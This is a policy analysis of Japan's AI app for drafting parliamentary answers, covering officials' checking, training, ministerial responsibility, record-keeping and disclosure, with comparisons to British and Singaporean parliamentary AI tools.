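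The app could make errors easier to catch by showing each sentence in a draft beside the passage that supports it. Checking would then take seconds instead of another search. The app should also highlight any sentence that has no supporting passage. The agency could measure how well officials check by planting known errors in practice drafts and counting how many they find, as airports do with images of weapons in baggage scans. Ideally, some of these tests would take place late in the evening, with several drafts at once.

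Careful checking also takes up the time the app is supposed to save, so if an office expects everyone to finish an hour earlier, officials are likely to check drafts more quickly, whatever the rule requires.

### Will junior officials still learn the work?

Junior officials learn a policy partly by writing answers about it. They read what ministers said before, find out why some wording was kept or dropped, and see what the division head crosses out. If the app does the searching and writing, they may learn less and later be worse at judging its drafts.

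In its August slides, the Digital Agency accepts that relying too much on AI can weaken critical thinking and skills. It asks officials to have the "courage" not to hand over work that they don't understand or couldn't do themselves. It says staff should keep enough expertise to judge the output and to do important work when AI is unavailable. It also says younger officials should use AI actively but thoroughly master the basics, though it does not explain how they can master drafting while AI writes the drafts.

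Some experimental evidence supports the worry that relying on AI can hinder learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others, and were not significantly faster. Among those with the assistant, people who asked it to explain things did much better than those who handed over the task. Learning a software library in an afternoon is very different from learning pension policy over two years, but a ministry could apply the same lesson by having new officials write a first attempt, ask the app for another, and then discuss the differences with a manager.

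Experienced people may lose skills too. A 2025 study in Poland by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI, before and after clinics introduced it for other examinations. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused the fall.

Faster drafting could still help train officials if it gives them time to think about the policy and the purpose of the question, which is the agency's stated aim for the app. An official would probably learn more from an hour spent asking court staff why the posts were empty than from an hour searching old minutes for synonyms of "vacancy". But the app may not save that hour. According to AiSeek, one favourable comment in the Gennai survey was that work took longer with AI but reached a higher standard. If a section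 does save time but uses it to draft more answers, its officials will miss both the practice of searching minutes and the chance to learn more about the policy.

### The government's study group

The government's personnel reform plan of 28 July 2026 called for a study of the kind of civil servant Japan will need as AI spreads, including how to train and manage staff. A six-member group from universities, consulting and business, chaired by Osamu Umezaki of Hosei University, first met on 17 August. Matsumoto, who is both digital minister and the minister responsible for the civil service, opened the meeting.

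The secretariat lists as an issue the danger that heavy dependence on AI will leave officials with less experience and stop skills from passing to the next generation. It also says that junior staff may find it harder to see how their superiors reach decisions. If the division head corrects an AI draft directly, the junior official may never see the correction or hear the reason for it.

The same list includes the point that officials will sometimes be unable to use AI and will have to rely on their own knowledge. For example, when a lawmaker in a Diet committee asks an unexpected follow-up question, the officials sitting behind the minister have seconds to pass forward a fact or a warning. An official who only checked the draft may not have one ready.

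The minutes of the first meeting, which do not name the speakers, record differing opinions. One participant said that today's staff can judge AI's work because they once did it themselves. Later recruits will not have that unwritten knowledge, so the government may need to create places where people practise tasks that AI normally does. Another thought people should trust that officials will become capable in other ways, for example by getting out of the office more. A third view was that it doesn't matter whether someone uses AI, so long as they understand the quality required.

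That last view assumes that people can recognise a good answer without having written many. This may be true of grammar and layout, but it seems much less likely that they would notice the difference between "consider" and "promise", or a missing document.

Katsuya Uenoyama, who runs the AI company PKSHA Technology, made a related argument to the government's council on digital reform. He wrote that AI could make it impossible to train senior officials through years of experience, and that ministries would have to deliberately design another way to train them. He also thought that using AI to help junior staff with their existing tasks would relieve labour shortages only temporarily, and wanted ministries to redesign the work itself. PKSHA sells AI and so has an interest in larger projects, but his point about training doesn't depend on that.

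The study group's list of issues does not single out Diet answers, although the Digital Agency described the app to the group in August. The secretariat suggested analysing some jobs step by step to decide what people and AI should each do. Diet answers would suit that exercise well, because the stages are already clear and mistakes become public. The group planned to discuss the training of young officials in about October, settle the main issues in about December and finish its report in about January 2027, the month the app is due to enter full service. Any training the group recommends will therefore probably start after officials begin using the app routinely.

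## Who is responsible for the answer, and what changes for parliament?

The person who speaks in the Diet is responsible for the answer, even if software wrote the first draft. This is the government's position, and nothing in Japanese law contradicts it. The Digital Agency, in papers it published with the app, makes officials responsible for judging policy, working out the government's view and finalizing the text. 日本時事新聞 reports that the minister or other speaker then takes responsibility for the answer.

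### What the law requires

Article 66 of the constitution makes the Cabinet collectively responsible to the Diet, and Article 63 requires ministers to attend. Under Article 69, a Cabinet that loses a confidence vote in the House of Representatives must resign unless it dissolves the chamber within ten days.

The Diet Act, which governs how parliament works, lists who may help ministers in a debate: deputy chief cabinet secretaries, vice-ministers, parliamentary secretaries and, with the approval of the presiding officers, the heads of a few bodies such as the Fair Trade Commission. The chambers' rules let committees hear officials on details and technical points. Lawmakers can question all of these people. Neither the constitution nor the act regulates who writes the answers.

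The consequences of a wrong answer are mostly political. Ministers don't normally answer under oath, so the penalties for perjury don't apply. The House of Representatives' research bureau found that Shinzo Abe had made at least 118 statements as prime minister that conflicted with the facts about dinners for his supporters. In December 2020 Abe corrected his answers and apologised to both chambers, saying that his office had paid part of the costs without his knowledge. Although his staff had misinformed him, he still had to correct the answers himself, and so would a minister who blamed an app.

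An official who lets a false figure through can face discipline within the ministry, but the Diet has no vote on that official's job.

### What is different about a machine's draft

Ministers already read out answers written by officials. 法務省 (2025), an answer sheet for an upper-house committee on 22 May that year, contains full sentences about what the justice minister believes is essential. The ministry's judicial system department wrote them before the committee met. Anyone who objects to AI writing a minister's answers should explain why it is acceptable for a department to write them.

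People can explain what they wrote. A division head who wonders why a draft says "consider" instead of "promise" can ask its author, who may remember that the Finance Ministry refused to accept "promise". A language model can also give a plausible reason, but that reason may have nothing to do with how the model produced the word. The government's division of responsibility works only if an official can defend every sentence without referring to the app.

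This leaves much of the responsibility with whoever accepts the draft, often a junior official working late at night. If a ministry expects faster answers because it has the app, the managers who set that expectation share responsibility for the errors that result.

An official's favourite phrase normally stays within one section, but if most ministries draft with the same model, its tendencies could appear in a dozen ministers' answers in one week. Each minister would be responsible only for their own answers.

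### What Matsumoto told the Diet

On 3 April, Hisashi Matsumoto, then the digital minister, promised in the upper house's Budget Committee to be among the app's first users. He was replying to Masaaki Waki of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, according to *Japan Govt to Use AI to Help Draft Parliamentary Responses*. Matsumoto presented the plan as a response to staff shortages.

In late May, Mizuho Umemura of Sanseito, a right-wing opposition party, asked in a plenary session of the House of Councillors how far AI was making officials' work more efficient, and how much of that day's answer it had produced. "This answer was also drafted by Gennai," Matsumoto replied, according to Digital Today, which relied on the Japanese outlet ITmedia. He said it was hard to quantify AI's share of the whole process, but that staff had drafted his answer with Gennai and checked the facts before he gave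 final approval. The answer app was still in development, so he was presumably referring to Gennai's other tools.

Matsumoto gave a similar account at a press conference on 2 June, after a critical newspaper editorial. SendTech Times' *Japan’s Gennai AI Push Tests Public-Sector Guardrails For Diet Answers* reports him as saying that Gennai had already helped with recent committee and plenary answers. He said it found relevant government programmes and past answers, and sometimes produced the structure of a draft. He distinguished plenary sessions, where ministers read prepared answers, from committees, where he said he spoke in his own words.

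He also said the government should avoid using AI text unchanged "wherever possible", and should check any text it did use unchanged in even more detail. The agency later set a firmer rule for the answer app, telling officials not to adopt drafts as they stand.

Matsumoto is no longer digital minister. Toshiharu Furukawa held the post by November, according to a profile in 日本時事新聞. Matsumoto's way of speaking in committee was a personal habit that other ministers don't have to follow.

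### Does a "political judgment" style hand politics to software?

The app's most contentious feature may be the writing style that *AI App Aids Japan Govt Workers to Draft Parliamentary Answers* calls "political judgment". An obvious objection is that elected politicians should decide what is politically wise, but an official who chooses this style gets a ready-made decision from the app. No prominent politician seems to have attacked the feature publicly yet.

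Suppose a lawmaker asks whether the government will extend the proposed cut in the consumption tax on food beyond its two years. In the "policy explanation" style, the draft might state that the bill ends the cut in March 2029. In the "political judgment" style, the draft might add that the government will watch prices and respond appropriately. Shops, investors and the opposition would take that to mean an extension is possible. An official who chose the second draft because it sounded more sympathetic would be changing the government's position on the tax.

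The agency says officials keep the policy judgment and settle the text. That addresses the worry about software, but it leaves the decision with unelected officials. Still, officials have always written politically careful answers, and the minister has always been able to change them. The style setting mainly makes the choice to write such an answer quicker and less visible. A ministry could fix much of this by printing the chosen style on the answer sheet and showing the minister both versions whenever they would commit the government to different things.

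### Will answers become emptier or more consistent?

Umemura told Matsumoto that answers should not become formulaic, even if officials use AI. Matsumoto replied that the opposite could happen, because if AI shortened the preparation, staff could spend more time on the content and write more courteous and constructive answers.

His reply depends on officials getting that time and using it for content. It also assumes that empty answers come from haste, but many are deliberate. In the May 2025 sheet, Katsuo Yakura of the party Komeito, concerned that no fast remedy existed, asked whether the justice minister was considering measures against biased or mistaken uses of court data by AI, and against the spread of false information based on it. The prepared reply promises to monitor how people use the planned database of civil judgments and to take "necessary" steps, including educating users.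 The more candid background note says that the body running the database could cancel a user's contract, but that this is in some respects hard to call a fast-acting remedy.

Officials wrote that reply without the app, and they relied on old answers long before it existed. If the app learns its tone from a library of cautious replies, it will probably produce more of them. Adding background notes to the library would give it better material, but a frank admission meant only for the minister could then end up in the answer read aloud.

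Consistent answers help the Diet as well as ministers. When the government repeats the same words for years, lawmakers can tell at once that a new phrase is significant.

The agency could test Umemura's worry fairly easily. It could show readers a mix of questions and answers from before and after the app's introduction, hide the dates, and ask whether each answer addresses the question. Lawmakers from several parties would be good judges, since they are the ones frustrated by empty answers.

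### Does predicting questions help ministers evade them?

The French broadcaster franceinfo's headline, *Au Japon, l'IA aide les ministres à répondre aux questions piégeuses*, presents the app as help for ministers facing trick questions. A critic could argue that a follow-up question is one of the few ways to get a minister to go beyond a prepared answer, and that if the app suggests the follow-up the night before, the minister will have a prepared answer to that as well.

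A minister who expects a question about costs can bring the figure instead of promising to supply it later, which is why officials have always prepared for follow-ups. The app can't distinguish a minister who wants to inform the committee from one who wants to avoid saying anything of substance, and the same preparation helps both.

The app's analysis of the original question is easier to defend than its predictions of follow-up questions. The lawmaker's office can correct a misreading at the question briefing, and both sides gain when the minister prepares for the right subject. Predicted follow-ups stay inside the ministry, so the lawmaker's office can't correct them. A prediction could still do some good if it exposes a weakness in the policy that officials then fix, but officials working at 11 at night are more likely to change only the wording of the answer.

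Prediction would become more intrusive if officials used it to profile individual lawmakers, and doing so could break the Gennai standards' rule against inferring unstated beliefs. Officials would have plenty of material to use. The Diet's records contain 2,149 statements by Furukawa alone, according to his profile, although he made 654 of them while chairing proceedings. The agency should explain the limits of the follow-up function.

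### Should ministers disclose that they used AI?

Umemura learned by asking that Gennai had drafted Matsumoto's answer. Neither the constitution nor the Diet Act requires a minister to volunteer this.

Disclosure would let lawmakers look harder at answers that began as AI drafts and compare their accuracy with that of other answers. It would also discourage ministries from using the app where they would be embarrassed to admit it. The best argument against disclosure is Matsumoto's difficulty with numbers. An official may use AI to find one old answer, or to write three drafts and discard them all. A label that covered both cases would soon be on nearly every answer, and lawmakers would learn very little from it. Another argument against disclosure is that ministers don't announce which official wrote their text.

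British lawmakers have asked similar questions. The Cabinet Office minister Nick Thomas-Symonds said in a written answer of 19 May that officials used AI among other tools when drafting legislation, most often to check and critique drafts (*Cabinet Office*, 2026). Asked about transparency when AI helps draft advice to ministers, the technology minister Ian Murray pointed to a framework with guidance and a self-assessment for government teams (*Ministers*, 2026). Neither reply would help anyone trace AI's part in a particular document.

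For Japan, a regular report from each ministry would probably be more informative than a label on each answer. It could show how many answers officials used the app for, how many they rewrote from scratch, and how many the minister later had to correct. Any member of the Diet could request those figures in a written question.

### Must ministries keep the prompts and drafts?

Japan's public records law of 2009 requires ministries to create documents that let people trace how the government reached its decisions, except in minor matters. It covers any document, including an electronic one, that an official made or obtained in the course of work and that the ministry holds and its staff keep for the organisation's use. The information disclosure law uses the same definition.

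Whether the law covers a draft from the app therefore depends partly on what the official does with it. A prompt that one person types and never shares looks like a private note, though less so if the ministry stores it in a common log. A draft is much more clearly for the organisation's use if it goes to the division head for approval, or if an official saves it in the document library for colleagues to search.

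Ministries normally keep answers and expected questions for the Diet for ten years, but even when the law covers a paper, they can discard it within a year if it had little influence on a decision. The Digital Agency's *Press room* (2026) includes updates to its record of files discarded under such short retention periods. An early AI draft could easily fall into this group, even if one of its sentences reached the minister.

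Ministries may also refuse a request for a draft or black out its contents. The disclosure law lets them withhold internal deliberations if releasing them would unduly harm the frank exchange of opinions. This reason is strong the night before a committee meets and weaker a year later, when the answer is in the minutes. Even then, a draft showing that officials considered a franker reply could be awkward. Some final sheets do become public. A lawyer's website carries the Justice Ministry's sheet from 2025, including the background note.

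Without any record of how an answer was drafted, nobody could find out whether a false figure came from the model, an old document or a manager's mistake. But officials may fairly object that keeping every prompt would make them afraid to experiment, and would make the useful records hard to find among thousands of half-finished requests. A reasonable compromise would be to keep, for each delivered answer, the AI draft it started from, the list of sources, the style setting and the name of the model. Ministries could delete the abandoned attempts.

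The government does not appear to have published a rule specifically for the answer app's prompts and drafts. According to its presentation of 7 September 2026, the internal affairs ministry, which is responsible for the disclosure law, is considering how to update the general laws on administration for a government that uses AI. The Cabinet Office is responsible for the records law, so it and the ministry will have to agree.

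### When lawmakers use AI too

Lawmakers can use the same technology to write questions, and one did so in the Diet in 2023. At his June press conference, Matsumoto shared the concern that debate would lose its meaning if both the questioner and the government relied on AI, SendTech Times reported.

Some politicians in foreign parliaments have already used AI output in their speeches. On 2 June, a Canadian member told the House of Commons that he had photographed an opposition motion during the debate and asked an AI what it thought, then introduced its response (openparliament.ca, 2026). The National (2026) reported that a politician named Oliver read out a chatbot's note to its user along with the speech: "Here's a more natural, flowing version of that section".

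These cases are embarrassing because the politicians let AI supply their opinions or failed to read the text first. AI is better used for research. The American media scholar Stuart Brotman (2026) wants it in congressional hearing rooms because it would always be able to retrieve an earlier contradiction and supply another follow-up question. A Japanese opposition member with two assistants could benefit from the same help. The government has ministries to search old minutes, and now the app too. If the opposition has no good tools of its own, ministers will face easier questioning.

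Lawmakers' use of AI could also undo the app's benefits. If the app cuts the work on each answer by a fraction s, the total workload returns to its original level once the number of answers grows by s / (1 − s). For example, a 25 percent increase in questions, or about 400 notices on top of the 1,585 in this year's survey, would cancel out a 20 percent cut. Speaking time doesn't limit written questions. It does limit how many questions a member can ask aloud, but ministries have to prepare for every question in a notice, including those the member never reaches.

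### The proposals of July 2026

A cross-party group of lawmakers wants parliament to have its own AI. On 7 July 2026, the group published proposals for strengthening the legislature. Its leaders are Masaaki Taira, a former digital minister from the Liberal Democratic Party, and Takahiro Anno, who leads the small opposition party Team Mirai. The 18 listed members come from seven parties, which do not include Umemura's party, Sanseito.

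The group proposes that Diet members and the chambers' staff get access to Gennai, or that parliament build a separate system. It suggests using AI to summarise research material, check the wording of bills and prepare expected questions and answers. It wants people to make the final check on anything the AI produces, and it asks for user training, log management and attention to political neutrality.

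Sharing Gennai would be cheaper and quicker, since the Digital Agency already planned to include the House of Representatives' secretariat in the rollout. But opposition members would then prepare questions to the government on a platform the government runs. Members would have reason to worry about the logs even if nobody at the agency looked at them. The proposals include log management but don't specify who would control the logs. A separate system, or at least logs that only parliament can open, seems worth the extra cost.

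Some of the other proposals would affect Diet answers more directly:

- **Question notices:** An electronic system would record the content and time of each notice, replacing a relay through the chambers' committee staff. The group wants to preserve the staff's role in preventing mistakes.
- **Devices:** Members and ministers could use computers and tablets with a network connection in plenary sessions. In committee, both questioners and those answering could go online.
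- **Records:** The minutes would distinguish between members who have the same name, and the chambers would make their websites easier for AI to read. The lower house's site still uses Shift_JIS, an old Japanese text encoding, and staff edit its pages by hand.

Network connections could change committee questioning considerably. The app takes minutes to draft an answer, too slow for a follow-up question that needs a reply in seconds. A lawmaker, however, could search the parliamentary record while the minister was speaking and read out a contradiction in the next question. The group notes that 40 of 53 parliamentary chambers in OECD countries, most of them wealthy democracies, allowed devices in both plenary and committee meetings in 2019. It suggests adopting the British House of Commons rule against reading continuously from a screen, which would also discourage people from reciting AI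 text.

According to the proposals, allowing devices needs only an agreement between the parties. Electronic notices need changes to the chambers' rules and coordination with the government, and access to Gennai needs money and the Digital Agency's cooperation. The group also wants ministers who are abroad to be able to answer committees online under certain conditions, but lawmakers would first have to clarify the constitution and the Diet Act.

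Taira's group handed the proposals to the heads of both chambers on 24 July, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Lawmakers Propose AI Use for Diet Reform* (2026). Taira said the heads had promised that the chambers' steering committees would discuss the proposals, aiming to start on whatever they could. The electronic notice system would be a good place to begin, because it would help officials whether or not they use the app and show everyone which parties send their questions late.

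## What have earlier Japanese trials and other governments learned?

Japan's economy ministry planned a trial of AI for Diet answers in late 2016, almost ten years before the answer app opened, but the plan doesn't appear to have led to a lasting service. Britain and Singapore now run AI tools that search their parliamentary records, and both have extended them since the first trials. British officials may also draft written answers with general AI tools, though their government doesn't count how often they do. None of the three countries seems to have published a test of the accuracy of AI-drafted answers to parliament, so the Digital Agency has no proven example to copy.

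### The economy ministry's trial

*Experimental AI solution in Japan parliament*, a blog post of 7 December 2016, relayed press reports that the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry would try to have a program write the texts read out in the Diet. The Guardian, as quoted on the British blogger Mark Pack's site (*Will Parliamentary Questions start being answered by artificial intelligence?*), described a more modest plan. An official facing a question about energy saving would get the relevant data and a list of debating points from past answers to similar questions, but would still have to write the answer.

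The earlier trial had the same aim as today's app, to shorten the long hours officials spend preparing answers. Other parts of the government might adopt the system if the trial went well. The government planned to start by giving the system summaries covering five years of parliamentary business, according to GovInsider's *Japan trials AI for parliament use*, which relied on the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun.

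A five-year archive is short for drafting answers to parliament. The Justice Ministry's April 2026 reply on assistant judges drew on an answer from 2016, which such an archive would not have contained.

The National Diet Library's catalogue lists a September 2017 report on applying AI to the Diet's minutes, which the ministry commissioned from the Nomura Research Institute, a consultancy. No service followed, and the ministry does not appear to have explained why publicly. A plausible reason is that software in 2017 could find and sort old answers, but language models could not yet write a dependable paragraph from them, so even a successful tool would have helped only with the search.

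In 2016, as now, the government made wider use depend on the results of a trial. The Digital Agency had little to learn from, and the next team to try this will have just as little if the agency doesn't share its results.

### ChatGPT reaches the Diet

On 29 March 2023 Kazuma Nakatani, an opposition member of the lower house, used OpenAI's ChatGPT to help question Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in a debate on a COVID-19 policy bill. Nakatani had asked the chatbot what it would ask the prime minister if it were a member of the house, Taipei Times (2023) reported. One of the chatbot's questions was whether Kishida had listened enough to local governments and healthcare workers, and how they were responding to the bill. Kishida replied with a text that officials had helped him prepare.

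Nakatani also read out an answer he had ChatGPT write and called it "more sincere and focused" than Kishida's, according to The Japan News' *ChatGPT raises host of issues over extent of usage* (2023). Kishida lightheartedly insisted that his own was better, according to the South China Morning Post's *ChatGPT competes with Japanese prime minister for best responses*.

The contest favoured the chatbot because nothing it wrote committed the government to anything. The chatbot also had no access to the government's files, so when asked whom the government had consulted, it could write something sympathetic but couldn't look up the facts. The answer app can search whatever officials register, which solves much of this problem. It does less to prevent unwanted commitments, since a draft that sounds sincere may still promise something nobody has agreed to.

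At a briefing on 11 April 2023, the economy minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, argued for actively using ChatGPT. Ten days later he was more cautious, telling reporters that AI could be a powerful supplement but that "it is the job of humans to come up with the final answers". The Digital Agency's rules for the answer app reflect much the same view.

Others objected more strongly. Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, a professor at Keio University, warned that AI "could effectively take over legislative power". Shinji Hirai, the governor of Tottori prefecture, blocked ChatGPT on the prefecture's office computers and argued that using a machine's words as answers to the assembly would mean abandoning democracy. But the city of Fujioka planned to explore using ChatGPT for answers to its council.

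A rule that officials must check and finalize the text addresses part of Hirai's objection. But he also thought it was important for staff to gather information themselves, and the app does much of that work.

### The Digital Agency's first tests

From December 2023 to March 2024, the Digital Agency tested text-writing AI with staff from central ministries and some local governments to find out whether it made their work more efficient, and for which tasks. The agency later released sample prompts and test cases, according to an archive's summary of its *2023年度 デジタル庁・行政における生成AIの適切な利活用に向けた技術検証を実施しました*.

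Publishing test cases is useful because anyone can rerun them on a newer model. The agency doesn't appear to have published any for the answer app, although Diet minutes would supply thousands of real questions with the answers ministers gave.

The agency had also been running AI workshops for officials since 2023, and Apolitical describes two lessons from them. The first was that AI needed considerable adjustment before staff could test it in real administrative work. The second was that nobody could tell how useful AI was in a system that barred confidential information. The second lesson was one reason the agency built Gennai, and it applies to Diet answers because officials usually can't make a draft public before the minister speaks.

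The agency also found that chat tools alone brought little fundamental improvement. That finding supports building an app around the steps of one job, but it doesn't show that this app is better than chat.

### Parlex in Britain

Parlex is the closest British equivalent to the search half of the answer app. The Incubator for AI, a team inside the British government, built it to search debates and written questions by meaning and to write summaries with citations. Ministers' private offices use it for briefings and debate preparation, according to *Parlex*, an official record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in December 2025. Teams working on a bill use it to see what members of parliament think of the bill.

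Parlex has more in common with Gennai's older app for searching past answers than with the drafting app, because it does not draft the minister's reply. Its archive covers debates since 2020 and written questions since 2014, whereas Japan's searchable minutes go back to 1947.

The pilot had about 400 registered users when the department published its record. By July 2026 there were more than 700 active users, according to the Incubator's page *Building better government*. The team had introduced Parlex in the Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office in November 2025. It had also released free software that lets other language models search the parliamentary record.

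There is much less evidence about whether Parlex saves time. In 2025 the government gave measured results for two of the Incubator's other tools, including a transcription tool that cut an hour from writing up a one-hour meeting. For Parlex it reported only early user testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government*. The December record gives no measurements to support its promise to cut research "from hours to minutes", and describes the evaluation as still in progress. The UK Government's digital roadmap mentions pilots in five teams and a "potential" to save thousands of hours. Growing use of Parlex among officials is a good sign, but some of the growth comes from opening it to more offices.

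The British record is more informative than anything Japan has published about how its app works. It names the model (an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, now old), lists the sources and describes the known risks. One entry describes the option of asking a language model to interpret what users mean, and notes that this could add bias. Japan's app does this kind of interpreting when it analyses questions.

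Parlex puts a pink border around AI-written text and tells users never to treat a summary as a definitive source. A border would help less in Japan because officials export the draft to Word, where the model's sentences look the same as the division head's.

The Incubator has also presented Parlex as a forecasting tool. *Forecasting parliamentary reaction through past debate analysis* says Parlex can analyse old debates to suggest how members would respond to a policy proposed the next day. But Parlex's guidance warns that the tool is not meant to predict the outcome of bills and may miss tone and political context.

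The Japanese app's predictions are narrower, which makes them easier to test. If it suggests five follow-up questions and the lawmaker asks two, one of which was on the list, the app has predicted half of what the lawmaker asked, and a fifth of its suggestions were right. After each committee meeting, officials could work out both figures from the minutes.

A smaller British tool shows that a basic test can take little effort. ParliAI, from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), emails staff about parliamentary business relevant to their work. Its users checked the results for two weeks in April 2024. They judged everything it selected to be relevant, compared with 7 percent of written questions and 13 percent of spoken contributions under the previous approach, according to ONS Data Science Campus' *ParliAI*.

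That test counts irrelevant results, but a missed document does more harm in a Diet answer than an irrelevant one. ParliAI's developers also instructed the model to copy sentences exactly, and were building a check that each one appeared word for word in the original. The Japanese app would benefit from the same precaution when quoting past answers, since the check would catch a misquotation that changed "consider" to "promise".

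### How British officials draft written answers

In 2024 Rishi Sunak's government announced a trial of AI for drafting replies to parliamentary questions, with a person vetting the drafts, according to Nover's *Britain’s AI test-drive*. The government does not seem to have published the results. Officials can now choose to use general AI tools for written answers.

In March 2025, Feryal Clark (2025) said in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* that her department had no specific policy on using AI to answer parliamentary questions, but that policy officials reviewed every response for accuracy and consistency. A month later, Baroness Smith (2025), the leader of the House of Lords, gave much the same answer for the whole government in *Government Departments*.

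In January 2026 a member of the UK House of Lords asked what proportion of written answers officials had researched or drafted with AI. Baroness Smith (2026) replied in *Written Questions* that the government doesn't collect that figure and has only general guidance on AI. Without that figure, nobody can find out whether ministers have to correct AI-assisted answers more often than others. Japan could easily avoid this problem because its officials will do much of the work in one app, so the Digital Agency should be able to count drafts from its own logs.

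Britain's Department for Education (DfE) has a tool that is closer in form to the answer app, although it handles letters. Staff paste in a letter, and the tool drafts a reply for them to review. Writing a reply by hand took about 30 minutes, according to DfE's *Correspondence Drafter*. Recording such a baseline before introducing a tool lets a department measure the time saved later, but Japan still lacks one for Diet answers.

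The British government has also dropped a tool called Redbox, a secure chat service from the Incubator that had more than 6,000 users and 1.3 million messages. The team closed it in 2025 because departments could by then buy Microsoft's Copilot or Google's Gemini. The government kept Parlex, probably because those products lacked a good way to search parliament's record.

This is relevant to the Fiscal System Council's worry that Gennai duplicates private services. Almost any good model can draft answers, so the app's most reliable advantage over a commercial assistant is its document library and the ministries' habit of filing documents there.

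### Pair Search in Singapore

Pair Search is a search engine, open to anyone, for Singapore's parliamentary debates, court judgments and legislation. Open Government Products, a government software team, developed it with parliament, according to the Parliament of Singapore's *AI-powered search engine for Singapore's Hansard Reports* (2024). Pair Search matches text by meaning as well as by keyword, and a language model can analyse several results together.

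About 2,700 people had made 8,300 searches of the parliamentary record with Singapore's AI-powered search engine by April 2024, a few months after its quiet launch. The team behind it told The Straits Times that 84 percent of users who clicked on a result found what they wanted in the first ten results (*AI-powered search engine makes S'pore Parliament debates more accessible*).

The team now publishes figures every quarter, and Open Government Products' *Pair Search* (2026) gives these for the third quarter:

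| Measure | Third quarter | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Average weekly repeat users | 419 | up 4% |
| Searches with a click | 27,912 | up 14% |
| Average highest click rank | 2.27 | down 25% |
| Cost per search | $0.49 | up $0.33 |
| Total cost | $31,600 | up 180% |

The click rank is the position of the highest result that a user opens, so a lower number is better. The average for other official search tools is 23, according to Pair's product page. The difference is impressive, but people tend to click near the top of any list, and searches without a click aren't counted.

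Those searches are common. Dividing the total cost by the cost per search gives about 64,500 searches, so only about 43 percent led to a click. In the other searches, some users presumably read what they needed in the preview text, and some gave up.

Costs rose much faster than use. In the same quarter the team connected Pair Search to Pair Chat, a chatbot that can now search the records and cite them in its answers. The chatbot's searches might explain some of the missing clicks, if they count towards the total. The team lists Pair Search as "in maintenance", which suggests it will keep running mainly as a component of other tools.

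The Digital Agency could publish similar figures for both its Diet apps without surveying officials again. The figures would show whether officials used the app again after first trying it, though not whether its drafts were correct.

### The tools side by side

The Japanese entries follow 日本時事新聞's account of the launch and Jiji's list of the app's sources.

| Tool | Task | Source documents | Users | Human approval | Published evaluation |
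|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer app, Japan | Analyse questions, find documents, draft spoken answers, predict follow-ups | Diet minutes, past answers, papers that officials register | No count published; 102 evaluators during development | Officials check the draft, the ministry settles the text, the speaker takes responsibility | Survey of whether officials want to use it |
| Parlex, UK | Search and summarise parliamentary business | Debates since 2020, written questions since 2014, committee hearings | More than 700 active | Users check summaries against the record | None found; still in progress in December 2025 |
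| General AI tools, UK | Help draft written answers | Depends on the tool and the official | Government keeps no count of answers | Policy officials review every answer | None found for written answers |
| Pair Search, Singapore | Search and analyse public records | Debates, court judgments, legislation | 419 weekly repeat users | Users judge the results | Quarterly figures on use, click rank and cost |

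The Japanese app attempts the most and has the least evidence behind it, partly because it is only five weeks old. If Parlex or Pair Search returns a poor result, the user has to search again, but a minister could end up reading out a poor draft from the answer app in parliament the next morning.

### Days to reply, or one night

The three British written answers about AI took 8, 12 and 14 days, whereas Japanese ministries have about seven hours for the last answer of the night. An extra hour spent checking an AI draft would take up about a seventh of that time, while a British official could leave the check until the next day. A tool that works well for British written answers could therefore produce drafts that take too long to check for Diet committees.

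A British written question arrives as a complete sentence, whereas a Japanese question notice may be only a few words long, and the lawmaker can follow up on the spot. British experience with written answers is therefore no guide to the Japanese app's functions for analysing the question, preparing for the briefing and predicting follow-ups.

Japan's own written questions would make a fairer comparison, since the Cabinet has seven days to reply, but the answer app doesn't cover them. British ministers also answer questions aloud in the chamber, where members can ask supplementary questions, and private offices use Parlex to prepare for debates. That is much closer to Diet work, but the British government has published no figures on how well Parlex works for this.

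Results about search should apply best to Japan's app, because finding an old statement is a similar job in London, Singapore and Tokyo. The agency could test this with answer sheets that officials wrote before the app existed. For example, given the question about assistant judges and the Justice Ministry's files, the app should find all four pieces of reference material that officials attached.
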